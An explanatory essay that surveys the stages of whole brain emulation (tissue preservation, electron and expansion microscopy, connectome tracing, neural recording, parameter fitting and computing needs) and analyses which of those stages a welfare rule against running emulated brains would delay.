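# Which steps toward brain emulation would welfare restrictions delay?

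## What brain emulation involves and why welfare rules might delay it

A whole brain emulation would be a computer model of a brain, built from detailed scans and accurate enough to behave as the original does. Nobody has yet produced one for any animal. If emulations turned out to be able to suffer, governments, funders or researchers might adopt welfare rules to protect them. How much these rules would delay emulation depends on which steps require running a whole emulated brain. Testing and correcting a finished model requires this, but most of the work is preserving tissue, imaging it, tracing neurons and building computers, which does not.

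The usual account of what brain emulation involves comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that Sandberg and Bostrom published after a two-day workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues updated it in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which reviews progress in roundworms, zebrafish larvae, fruit flies, mice and humans. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. The workshop and the 2025 report both deliberately left ethics aside, so neither identified the steps that a welfare rule would affect.

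### Emulation and simulation

A brain simulation gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, by whatever internal means. An emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model could convincingly imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but the diary holds too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

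Sandberg and Bostrom also give a stricter version. A brain has a state x(t) that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). The computer model has its own state X(t), rule F and output function G. It simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, its outputs stay within some tolerance of the brain's. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as f when each model state is paired with a brain state. Taken literally, these definitions rule out chaotic systems, in which tiny initial differences grow until the model no longer tracks the original, and brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.

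Researchers have not settled how detailed an emulation must be. The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from abstract information processing down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants favoured levels four to six, which run from networks of spiking neurons to models that also track ion channels and chemical concentrations. The approach assumes that at some level, the finer details stop mattering to the brain's larger-scale behaviour. If no such level exists, emulation is probably infeasible.

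There is no official parts list either. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by the project lead of the 2025 report, proposes a minimum:

- a connectome, which is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them;
- certain non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones;
- an accurate model of neural activity based on those factors;
- plasticity, the lasting change in neurons and connections through activity, on which learning and memory depend.

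No existing model has all of these, and plasticity is the one most often missing. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo written with help from an AI model, notes that most demonstrations freeze the strengths of the connections between neurons. A frozen model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it cannot learn or form new memories.

### The order of the steps

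Work on a brain starts while the animal is alive. Researchers record its neurons with electrodes, or engineer the neurons to carry proteins that glow during activity and film them through a microscope. They may also switch some neurons on or off with light and watch how the others respond. Researchers use the recordings to help set the model's parameters, and later test the model against them.

Mapping destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and image each section with an electron microscope. A newer method swells the tissue in a gel until light microscopes can resolve its synapses, the junctions between neurons. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron through them, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*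 (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a current example, which covers the fly's brain and the rest of its central nervous system. The American research campus HHMI Janelia made it with Google and other partners.

A connectome alone is not enough to emulate a brain. Biologists have had the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, with its 302 neurons, since 1986, but a faithful emulation of the worm still does not exist. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes a connectome as a large matrix in which each entry counts the synapses from one neuron to another. The matrix lacks the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. Researchers have to find these values by fitting, which means adjusting them until the model's activity resembles what they recorded.

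Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) stress in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* that fitting is difficult because many different sets of parameters can produce the same activity, and more data alone does not show which set is right. They propose to train a machine-learning system on pieces of tissue for which scientists have both a detailed molecular image and measured responses. The trained system would then predict parameters from images of other brains, including brains whose activity nobody has recorded. The paired data needed for training do not yet exist.

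Once the parameters are set, a computer can run the model, updating every neuron as signals spread through the network. Researchers can attach a simulated or robotic body, so that the model's outputs move the body and the results return as sensory input. To validate the model, they compare its activity with recordings that they held back from the fitting, and its behaviour with that of the original animal. A mismatch may mean that the scan missed something, that the recordings were insufficient, or that the neuron model was too simple. Fixing it can require anything from changing a parameter to doing new experiments on living animals, and then researchers run the model again. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the field to learn from these repeated tests which biological details an emulation needs, so the number of rounds is hard to predict.

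### Which steps must wait for others

For one brain, taken from living tissue to corrected model, the order is close to fixed.

| Step | What must come first | Does a whole-brain model run? |
|---|---|---|
| Record activity | A living animal | No |
| Preserve and scan | Any recording of the same animal | No |
| Reconstruct the wiring | Images | No |
| Fit the model | Wiring, plus recordings or a way to infer function | Sometimes, if researchers tune the whole model at once |
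| Run it | Parameters and a large enough computer | Yes |
| Validate it | A run, plus reference data | Yes |
| Correct it | A known fault | Yes, when researchers test the correction |

The field as a whole has much more freedom in the order of its work. Sandberg and Bostrom judged most of the necessary capabilities to be independent of one another or to form clusters that advance together, as microscopy and image processing do. They found few clear cases in which one capability had to be finished before work on another could start. Chip makers improve computers whether or not anyone wants to emulate a brain, and one team can refine its scanning while another fits neuron models to a different species. But Sandberg and Bostrom also warned that slow progress in one area can hold back others by reducing the demand for their results and the money available to them, so welfare rules that slow one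 area could also delay others.

Schons is less optimistic about the sequence. Schons expects AI to greatly speed up some parts of the work, but doubts that the gains will multiply across "a pipeline with dozens of sequential dependencies and failure modes". This is compatible with the roadmap's point, which is about developing methods, work that can advance in many areas at once. Schons is writing about putting actual tissue through every stage, where chemistry and physics limit the speed.

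The 2025 report also gives living brains a larger role than the 2008 roadmap did. The roadmap's three main capabilities were scanning, translating the scan into a model, and simulation. It left open how much functional information a scan could reveal, and one of its milestones was to show that a scan could reveal all of it. Zanichelli and colleagues make recording brain function a separate core capability, and they call inferring function from structure an unsolved problem. Unless a method like the one Kording and colleagues propose succeeds, all later steps will still depend on experiments on living animals.

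The order in which species are emulated creates a further dependency. In the roadmap, a first phase develops the methods on partial scans and partial models. A second phase starts once an automated pipeline can turn tissue into a running model, and it moves up through simple organisms such as *C. elegans*, insects or snails, small mammals and large mammals to humans. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a practical reason to emulate a mouse before a human. Scanning a brain and working out how its neurons function are largely independent problems, but the scan destroys the brain. A team that scanned a human brain and then discovered that it had missed an important molecule could not rescan the brain to find it. The memo therefore favors putting at least one complete mouse brain, and plausibly many, through the process before anyone commits to a human scan. This is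 an engineering precaution that a sufficiently impatient team could ignore, but if teams follow it, the human scan has to wait until emulated mice run and pass their tests.

### Why a running brain might matter when a stored map does not

A stored connectome is a static record, so it contains no process that could be pain or fear. A running emulation repeats the causal processes that go with pain and fear in the original brain. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) sets out both sides of the dispute over whether the emulation would also feel anything. One argument is that brain cells are physical systems, and a computer can calculate what they do, so we have to take seriously the possibility that an emulation would be conscious. The opposing argument is that consciousness may depend on the particular hardware of neurons, such as the way they convert signals between electrical and chemical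 form. Given this uncertainty, Sandberg, quoted by BioEdge, recommends assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, show how ordinary development work could do harm if that assumption is right. They imagine Emma, an emulation built from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her early processing is incoherent, and her developers improve it by trial and error. At one stage, her mind resembles that of a human who is dreaming or psychotic. Later, whenever she makes choices the developers dislike, they erase her memories, adjust her parameters and test her again. Bradley and Saad designed the story to show many wrongs at once, not as a forecast. They conclude that developers should delay such systems until they have resolved the ethical problems. The story matters here because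 much of the possible mistreatment happens during debugging, which no developer can skip.

Current models have already caused some unease. After the release of the male fly's connectome, people posted videos of virtual flies playing video games, and one Reddit user worried that the flies were being tortured. Mineault says that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Most of the demonstrations whose source Mineault could find did not even complete the loop from sensation to movement.

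Another argument for protecting emulations does not depend on whether they can suffer. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Scott Aaronson suggests that the law should treat deleting the last copy of an emulated person as murder, whether or not the emulation was conscious, because it would deprive society of an irreplaceable store of knowledge and experience. Such a rule would require laboratories to keep files, which would probably take up storage space rather than delay their work.

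### Delay to one step and delay to the whole project

Suppose dinner is a stew that takes two hours and rice that takes twenty minutes on another burner. The stew is the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that determines when a project finishes, so any delay to it delays dinner by the same amount. The rice has 100 minutes of slack, which is how long a step can be delayed without delaying the whole project. Starting the rice an hour late doesn't delay dinner, but starting it two hours late delays dinner by twenty minutes and makes the rice the critical path.

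A welfare rule could add years to one step of emulation but delay emulation itself little or not at all if another step finishes later. Which step will finish last is not settled. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated many possible futures for computing, funding, scanning and neuroscience, and found that the technology that most delayed emulation varied among them.

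A rule that postponed the first runs of an emulated human brain by two years would delay an emulation project by the full two years if the computer, the scan and the fitted model were all ready, but not at all if a large enough computer were still two years away. A rule that also covered emulated mice could start delaying the project much earlier, because a team that wanted a validated mouse emulation before scanning a human brain would have to postpone the scan too.

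## Preserving tissue, scanning it and building the computers

The time needed to preserve tissue, scan it and build a large enough computer partly determines when a rule against running emulated brains would start to delay a project. Published estimates for mapping a whole mouse brain range from about five to seventeen years, and the rule would start to matter much sooner if the lower estimate is right.

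### Fixing and cutting the brain

To map an animal's brain, technicians first kill the animal while pumping chemicals through the brain's blood vessels. The chemicals fix the tissue, preserving its fine structure before it can decay. Zanichelli and colleagues report that all methods of imaging static brain structure start this way. The technicians then remove the brain, whose cells have kept their shape but no longer send signals.

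Researchers who record from a living animal may have only minutes or hours, but they can cut, stain and image fixed tissue for as long as they need. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore consider mapping a whole mammalian brain difficult but achievable, whereas recording every neuron in one runs into physical limits. For the same reason, scans made during a ban on running emulations would still be usable after the ban ended.

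The main limit is size, because chemicals take time to diffuse into tissue and only small samples fit in microscopes. Technicians therefore have to cut up even fairly small brains. Pieces about 1 mm thick give good results, but smooth cuts get harder to make as brains get bigger. A bad cut can also cause problems well beyond the tissue next to it, because researchers have to trace each axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's signals, through many images. With images 20 nanometres apart, an axon passes through 50,000 of them per millimetre. If a section is missing anywhere along the way, researchers may be unable to tell which cell the far end of the axon belongs to.

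### Electron microscopy

For electron microscopy, technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes visible. In transmission microscopy, they cut sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and send an electron beam through each one. In scanning microscopy, they image the surface of a block, shave off a thin layer and image the new surface. They can shave off 25 to 100 nanometres with a diamond knife, or as little as 5 nanometres with an ion beam, which captures finer detail through the depth of the block but is generally slower over large areas.

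Scanning produces a stack of grey images made of voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. Researchers usually want voxels 10 to 20 nanometres across, because the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide. At 10 nanometres, a scan of a 500-cubic-millimetre mouse brain contains 500 quadrillion voxels.

Speed is therefore the main constraint. The fastest microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller beams that scan in parallel. They peak at 3.6 billion voxels per second but average only 100 to 200 million because of downtime and sample changes. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty such machines, running continuously, would need about four years to scan one mouse brain. At the same speed, a single machine would need about 190,000 years to scan a human brain. Only a handful of facilities have several fast machines, and one advanced instrument can cost up to $10 million.

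The images of a mouse brain would fill about one exabyte, or a million terabytes. That is probably not a barrier, because one compression method shrinks electron microscope images up to 128-fold without harming later tracing. A more serious shortcoming is that the images show the shapes of cells but little of their chemistry, such as the receptors and ion channels modellers need to know about.

### Expansion microscopy and protein barcodes

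Expansion microscopy starts with a fixed slice of tissue, typically 50 to 70 micrometres thick, and swells it in a gel. As the gel takes up water, it pulls the tissue apart evenly in every direction. An ordinary light microscope cannot distinguish points less than about 250 nanometres apart. If the gel swells 16-fold, points that were 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart, and the microscope can distinguish them.

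One recent method, LICONN, used this approach to image mouse brain tissue finely enough for researchers to trace every neuron in the sample. Imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took 6.5 hours on a standard, fairly inexpensive microscope. At that rate, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain, compared with about 80 for one of the fastest electron microscopes. A faster light microscope, ExA-SPIM, costs $175,000 to $250,000 and has imaged whole expanded mouse brains in 24 hours per colour, but far too coarsely for tracing every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues think the best route to larger brains is to combine optics of that speed with tissue preparation like LICONN's.

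Light microscopy also has the advantage of colour, which lets technicians identify the type of synapse by attaching fluorescent labels to particular proteins. LICONN revealed gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between cells, which electron microscopy usually misses.

Protein barcodes use colour to identify whole neurons. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, developed a version called PRISM. Viruses carry the genes for 18 proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes its own combination of them. After the animal's death, technicians expand the tissue and stain it repeatedly to read the combinations. Two fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same neuron, even if hundreds of micrometres of fibre between them are missing. In a test on mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with PRISM as with methods that use a single colour.

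The difficulty is getting the barcodes into enough neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues mention an injectable virus that reaches 5–20% of the brain's cells, which would leave most of them unlabelled. Repeated barcodes are less of a problem. With 25 proteins, each either present or absent, there are about 33 million possible barcodes, so many of the human brain's roughly 80 billion neurons would share one. But only about 10 million neurons would have the same barcode as a neuron they share a synapse with, and their positions would help to tell many of them apart.

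X-ray microscopes could avoid much of the slicing, because X-rays pass through several cubic millimetres of tissue. Researchers have already used these microscopes to image individual synapses. But the work generally requires a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, and synchrotrons receive far more requests for time than they can grant.

### Tracing and proofreading

Software first aligns the images, because even small shifts between them can make a thin fibre impossible to follow. Neural networks then group the voxels into cells. They can mistakenly split one neuron into several pieces or merge pieces of different neurons, so human proofreaders find and correct both kinds of error.

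Proofreading is the slowest part of the process. According to Schons, it takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches. The MICrONS project imaged a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing roughly 100,000 neurons, and by January 2025 proofreaders had finished about 2% of them.

PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in 2025, automates much of this work. It generates many possible ways of joining the fragments, and a second neural network, trained on neurons that people have checked, scores how much each resulting shape looks like a real neuron. Its developers increased proofreading speed 84-fold on high-quality images from one kind of electron microscope, but the gain may be smaller on poorer images.

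### What a mouse connectome would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron and that recent work on zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron. Even the lower figure is too high for mammals. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mouse neurons are harder to trace than those of a young fish.

According to Schons, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that the imaging for a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost a further $7–21 billion, and the whole project would take up to 17 years. Zanichelli and colleagues give a looser estimate for proofreading of "upwards of $1 billion".

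Schons now thinks expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER could make it possible to map a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short companion to the 2025 report, projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030.

Such a steep fall in proofreading costs is plausible. Schons says PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. If this means an hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours. At the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues assume, that would cost $74 million. Without the 84-fold improvement, it would cost about $6.2 billion, close to the bottom of Wellcome's range.

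But $74 million for proofreading would leave only $26 million for everything else, and Wellcome expected to spend about ten times that on imaging alone. Schons's total therefore requires much cheaper microscopy or even more automation. Later in the essay, Schons puts a first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions" and further ones in the tens of millions, once the microscopes are paid for. The higher figure seems more realistic for a first attempt.

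The five-year schedule is also optimistic. Wellcome allowed about five years just to collect the images, so a team using similar microscopes would have to finish almost all the tracing and proofreading while the images were still coming in. Funding problems could slow the work further. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched a five-year, $150 million programme to develop tools for mapping the brain's connections. Two of its prominent projects each aimed to map about 10 cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of a mouse brain. One of them, a $33 million effort led by Harvard, seems to have suffered from changes in NIH priorities in early 2025, though the technical work appears to be continuing without NIH support.

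For a human brain, Schons simply multiplies the cost by 1,000, which would put the first connectome at about $100 billion and later ones at tens of billions.

### The male fly map and the latest mouse results

The male fruit fly map gives an idea of what a finished connectome takes today. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) described the map in a preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, in October 2025, and *Cell* published it in September 2026.

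The fly's nervous system is the size of a poppy seed. According to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, researchers cut it into 66 pieces, which seven electron microscopes took a year to image. The finished map has 124 million synaptic connections. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports that it contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and that the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour.

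That works out at about half an hour per neuron, which fits Schons's figure for flies. At the same rate, a mouse brain would take more than 18,000 years of labour. If every mouse neuron needed 40 hours, the total would be about 1.5 million years. Nobody will map a mouse brain that way, so the date of the first mouse connectome depends heavily on how well tools such as PATHFINDER and PRISM work on a whole brain.

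There is no whole-brain connectome, or wiring map, of a mouse yet. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology describes the male fly connectome as the largest of a whole brain to date, and a mouse brain has about 400 times as many neurons. The newest mouse results cover single regions. preLights' *Eyewire II* highlights a wiring resource for the mouse retina. *最详细小鼠大脑运动皮层图谱绘成* (刘, 2026) reports on a map of the motor cortex, based on 547 experiments that traced where each small area sends signals. Researchers found 16 subregions with distinct patterns of connections. A map like this shows which areas are connected but not which individual neurons are, so it could not supply the wiring for an emulation.

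Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* mentions continuing research on fish and mice. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) covers a project to give more biologists access to connectomics methods. The project involves Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for a fruit fly connectome.

### Why computers run short of memory first

The arithmetic for a single neuron can be very simple. In a leaky integrate-and-fire model, one voltage *u* follows the equation

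τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + RI

The input current *I* pushes the voltage up, while the leak pulls it back towards its resting value, u_rest. *R* is the resistance of the cell membrane, and τ sets how slowly the voltage changes. When *u* crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. A computer can simulate this model with as few as four operations per simulated millisecond. A Hodgkin–Huxley model, which also tracks the ion channels that produce each electrical pulse, can need more than a thousand. For more detail, modellers can divide the neuron into compartments, each with its own voltage.

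Synapses usually take up most of the computation, because there are thousands for every neuron. The computer has to fetch the current state of each one, do a little arithmetic and store the result, typically every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. The state of a mouse brain model takes up 1 to 2 terabytes, so a program that read all of it at every step would have to move at least 10 petabytes per second to run in real time.

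Chips have improved much faster at arithmetic than at moving data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak computing speed has roughly tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, this amounts to gains of about 59,000-fold in arithmetic, 110-fold in memory and 29-fold in the links. Processors are therefore idle much of the time because data reaches them too slowly. In 2024, researchers used 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs) to simulate a simplified network with as many neurons as a human brain, and it ran slowly mainly because of communication between the chips.

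Memory size is a problem too. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model of a mouse brain needs about 0.1 petaFLOP/s, or 100 trillion operations per second, which a single modern GPU can manage. But the largest GPU memory they cite is 288 gigabytes, so holding the model would take four to seven of these GPUs. Schons assumes the model needs much more computation, 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s, but the same amount of memory.

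| Neuron model | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest possible neurons (Schons) | About 20 GPUs | About 20,000 GPUs |
| Five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, with synapses that change over short periods (Zanichelli and colleagues) | A fairly small cluster | A cluster close in capability to xAI's Colossus, which began with 100,000 GPUs |

Both estimates could be much too low. Zanichelli and colleagues leave out hormones and other modulators, non-neuronal cells and long-term plasticity. They also note that a realistic neuron might need hundreds of compartments. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on the level of detail. There is also no reliable estimate of the computing needed to fit a model before running it.

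An event-driven model can cut the arithmetic by a couple of orders of magnitude because the computer updates a synapse only when a signal arrives. This helps less when many neurons fire at once, and Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are hard to adapt to this method because their voltages change continuously. A team could also run its model slower than real time, which would reduce the demand for computing speed and data movement but not for memory.

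For now, computers are unlikely to determine when the first emulation is finished. Companies have already built AI clusters large enough to run the simpler models of a human brain, but nobody has a mouse connectome, let alone a human one. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* identifies experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models.

### Could any of these steps harm an emulation?

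Stored brain maps and idle computers contain no brain activity that could amount to suffering, so most of the work in preserving and scanning tissue is easy to classify. Tracing and hardware testing need closer examination because both involve running large programs.

During a project, the neural networks in tracing software process an image of every cell in a brain, but they only work out which voxels belong together. PATHFINDER, for example, scores the shape of a neuron but doesn't calculate when that neuron would fire, so it doesn't recreate any of the brain's activity. Any concern about the welfare of AI systems in general would apply just as much to software that traces roads in satellite photographs.

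Testing a computer is less clear-cut. Engineers need something to run on it, and the amount of traffic between the chips depends on how the neurons are connected. Zanichelli and colleagues left the links between chips out of one of their hardware comparisons, partly because an estimate would require accurate connectomes. A team might therefore want to test its computer with a real connectome and active model neurons. That would be an integrated run (a model of a whole brain active as one system) even if nobody cared about its behaviour and its parameters were mostly guesses, so a welfare rule could reasonably cover it. The team could avoid the problem by using artificial wiring with similar statistics, or by sending dummy messages between the chips without calculating any neural activity. Either would make the test somewhat less realistic, but probably wouldn't delay the computer much.

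A stored map could also contribute to harm later, if someone used it to build and run an emulation. The male fly map is openly available, so its makers have little control over what others do with it. This might justify restricting access to future maps, especially human ones, but it does not mean that making a map harms anyone. A badly drafted welfare rule could still cover scanning.

A rule that applied only to integrated runs would therefore barely affect these steps, but how long they take would determine when the rule began to cause delay. Suppose a ten-year ban on whole-mouse runs begins today, as a team starts mapping a mouse brain. If the map takes 17 years, the ban ends long before the team has anything to run. If the map takes five years, and the fitted model and computer are ready at the same time, the team must wait another five years.

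### Donor animals and human donors

Scanning does raise welfare questions about the animals that supply the brains. Each animal dies, and developing a method takes many more animals than the number of finished maps suggests. Schons describes hundreds of attempts before researchers managed to record from a larval zebrafish and then scan the same fish's brain. Barcoding also requires a procedure on the living animal, because its neurons need time to make the proteins. Animal research law covers this work, and any delay it causes would occur even if everyone agreed that emulations feel nothing, so that delay should not be attributed to protecting emulations.

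Human brains raise the question of consent. So far, researchers have only scanned small pieces at this level of detail. The largest is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, with roughly 16,000 neurons, of which proofreaders have completed about 100. A whole-brain donor would have to agree to much more, and might want researchers to preserve and map their brain after death but not to run a working copy of it. Permission to map a brain should therefore not count as permission to emulate it. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals instead of copying one person. In that case, it is unclear whether one donor's refusal should prevent a run or only require the team to remove that donor's data.

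Consent could also affect which scanning method a human project uses. Technicians can stain and expand a donated brain after death, but with current methods a donor would have to receive the barcode viruses while alive. Few people may be willing to undergo gene transfer throughout the brain for a better map. Without barcodes, a human project would have to rely on software such as PATHFINDER to trace about 86 billion neurons by shape alone.

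## Recording living brains and fitting parts of the model

A connectome leaves out numbers such as the strength of each synapse, which researchers for now have to get from living tissue. In mammals, this may well be harder than mapping the wiring. Very little of the work requires running a whole emulated brain, so a welfare rule would have little effect on it.

### Same wiring, different responses

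Suppose neuron A connects to neurons B and C, and C also connects to B. At rest, A and C are silent and B fires 10 times per second. Whenever A fires, C fires at the same rate. Two models can have this same wiring but different strengths for the connections onto B. A strength of +2 means each spike from the sending neuron adds two spikes to B's output, and a negative strength means each spike removes some.

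| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of A's connection to B | +2 | +0.5 |
| Strength of C's connection to B | −1 | +0.5 |
| B's firing when A fires 10 times per second | 20 per second | 20 per second |
| B's firing when only C fires, 10 times per second | 0 per second | 15 per second |

A researcher who only watched the circuit while the animal's senses drove A could not tell which model was right. Activating C alone would show which one was, because B would stop firing in one model and fire faster in the other. An emulation with the wrong strengths might seem accurate until something activated C without A.

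Real wiring is ambiguous in the same way. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two worm neurons, AFD and AIY. AFD has the molecular machinery to inhibit AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but it excites AIY by releasing neuropeptides, which are small signalling proteins.

A recent fruit fly model shows how much a single class of synapse can matter. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned the connectome of a female fly into a network of 172,433 simple spiking neurons, taking all the parameters from an earlier model without tuning them. When they presented an odour, 68% of the Kenyon cells, which help flies learn about smells, fired. In a real fly, only 5–10% of these cells respond to any one odour. The activity also continued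 after the odour had gone. The researchers then reduced the output of one class of neuron in the smell pathway to 15% of its original strength. Without any change to the wiring, the share of Kenyon cells that fired fell to a median of 6.8% across eight odours.

The same model also had a sign error. The APL neuron inhibits the Kenyon cells in a real fly but excited them in the model, because software had predicted the wrong transmitter from the microscope images.

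### Fitting the parameters

To fit a model, researchers give it the inputs that the real neurons received and measure how far its activity differs from the recording. Software then changes the parameters slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this until the model stops improving. With 10,000 parameters per neuron, a figure Schons uses for illustration, a model of a mouse brain would have 700 billion.

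Targeted stimulation gives much better information for fitting a model than recording activity alone. Randi and colleagues engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when active. They immobilised 113 animals, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded how the others responded. The recordings covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the worm's head. Only 6% of these pairs passed a strict test for a reliable connection.

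Randi and colleagues compared the results with predictions from a model based on the connectome. Across all pairs, the predictions were less accurate than always guessing the average response. Fitting the strengths and signs of the connections to the measurements helped, but the agreement was still poor. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they are not directly connected to. In mutant worms that lack one of the main ways of releasing these chemicals, the measurements matched the wiring somewhat better. A model with only the wired connections may therefore never fit the worm well, however much data researchers collect. One weakness of the experiment is that the engineered worms were less active than normal ones even before being immobilised.

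However, wiring does let a model reproduce a surprising amount of brain function. Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose function in the fly was already known, and seven worked as expected without tuning. Signals generally got through when a pathway supplied at least 2% of the receiving neuron's input. In one failure, a neuron that triggers escape jumps could not activate the motor neuron it controls. Real flies have an electrical connection there that the connectome does not include, and the pathway worked once the researchers added a substitute by hand. In a simulated body, the network reached 95% of 32 odour sources, compared with 18% for a network with shuffled connections.

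Another way to fill in missing parameters is to assume what task a circuit performs. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, kept the wiring fixed and used software to find parameters that made the network perform a visual task. The model predicted the activity of real neurons. Kording and colleagues object that parameters found this way may need refitting if the task changes. That is a serious limitation for emulation, because it is hard to say what single task a whole brain performs.

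Researchers may not need to record every neuron. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes theoretical work in which one wiring diagram allowed many patterns of activity, but recordings from a small subset of neurons were enough to show which pattern was correct. Partial recordings can also mislead. When researchers trained one artificial network to reproduce activity sampled from another, the copy sometimes matched the sample through a different internal mechanism. It is unclear how many neurons researchers would need to record in a mammal.

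### How much of a brain researchers can record

Electrodes record individual spikes with millisecond precision, but they usually reach at most a few thousand neurons at once, and they damage the tissue they pass through. Calcium imaging, in which active neurons glow under a microscope, covers far more cells but is too slow to detect every spike. Newer indicators that respond directly to voltage can show single spikes in tens of thousands of neurons in zebrafish larvae, though only for short periods.

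No one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, the threshold that Zanichelli and colleagues set for a whole-brain recording.

| Animal | Most neurons recorded together | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | About half of 300 when immobilised | The body twists and the head moves quickly |
| Zebrafish larva | About 80% of the brain | Slow sampling and a fixed head |
| Mouse | About 1 million of 70 million | Most neurons are too deep for light to reach |
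| Human | Very small samples during medical care | Recording requires surgery |

A smaller nervous system is not always easier to record. According to Schons, the worm figure falls to less than a third when the animal can crawl freely. This is partly why nobody has emulated a worm, even though researchers have had its connectome for 40 years.

Recording sessions are also short. One study recorded about 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each, at fewer than two images per second. Zanichelli and colleagues found that, for every animal they reviewed, recordings lasted at most about a hundredth of its lifespan.

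Schons assumes that a complete recording would sample each neuron 200 times per second. That would be 14 billion data points per second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. The best optical recordings sample about a million neurons 20 times per second, or about 20 million data points per second. A complete recording would need 700 times that rate for a mouse and 860,000 times that rate for a human.

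Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the effective data rate has grown about 100-fold since 2008. At that pace, recordings would reach the mouse rate in about 25 years and the human rate in about 50. This is probably optimistic for mammals, because light scatters in deep tissue, lasers heat it, and a brain can hold only so many electrodes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain extremely challenging for the foreseeable future.

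If a mouse emulation needed such a recording, this step would probably be the last to finish, and a temporary ban on running whole emulated brains might expire before delaying anything. The timing would be very different if researchers could infer most of the parameters from preserved tissue.

### Whether data is still the main barrier

Zanichelli and colleagues identified a lack of experimental data as the main barrier in 2025. The most useful datasets combine activity and wiring from the same animal, but very few exist, and those often lack information about the molecules at each synapse. Extra data can make models more accurate. In one group of models trained on recordings from 284 worms, the prediction error of the fastest-improving type fell by about a third each time the amount of training data doubled.

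The larval zebrafish project, a collaboration between Harvard, Janelia and Google, is one attempt to fill the gap. Its researchers recorded 70,000 neurons in one fish while it performed behavioural tasks, then scanned its brain. Schons reports that the work has cost more than $10 million since 2019, although later datasets should be much cheaper.

Work published in 2026 has not removed the barrier. In March, Kording and colleagues still lacked the data to train their proposed system. They think training it would require measurements from hundreds of synapse classes and cell types, each under several kinds of stimulation or drug. Automated equipment is getting close to the necessary speed. They suggest starting with the retina, because researchers can control the light going in and record the spikes coming out. If the method fails even there, they would consider the programme a failure.

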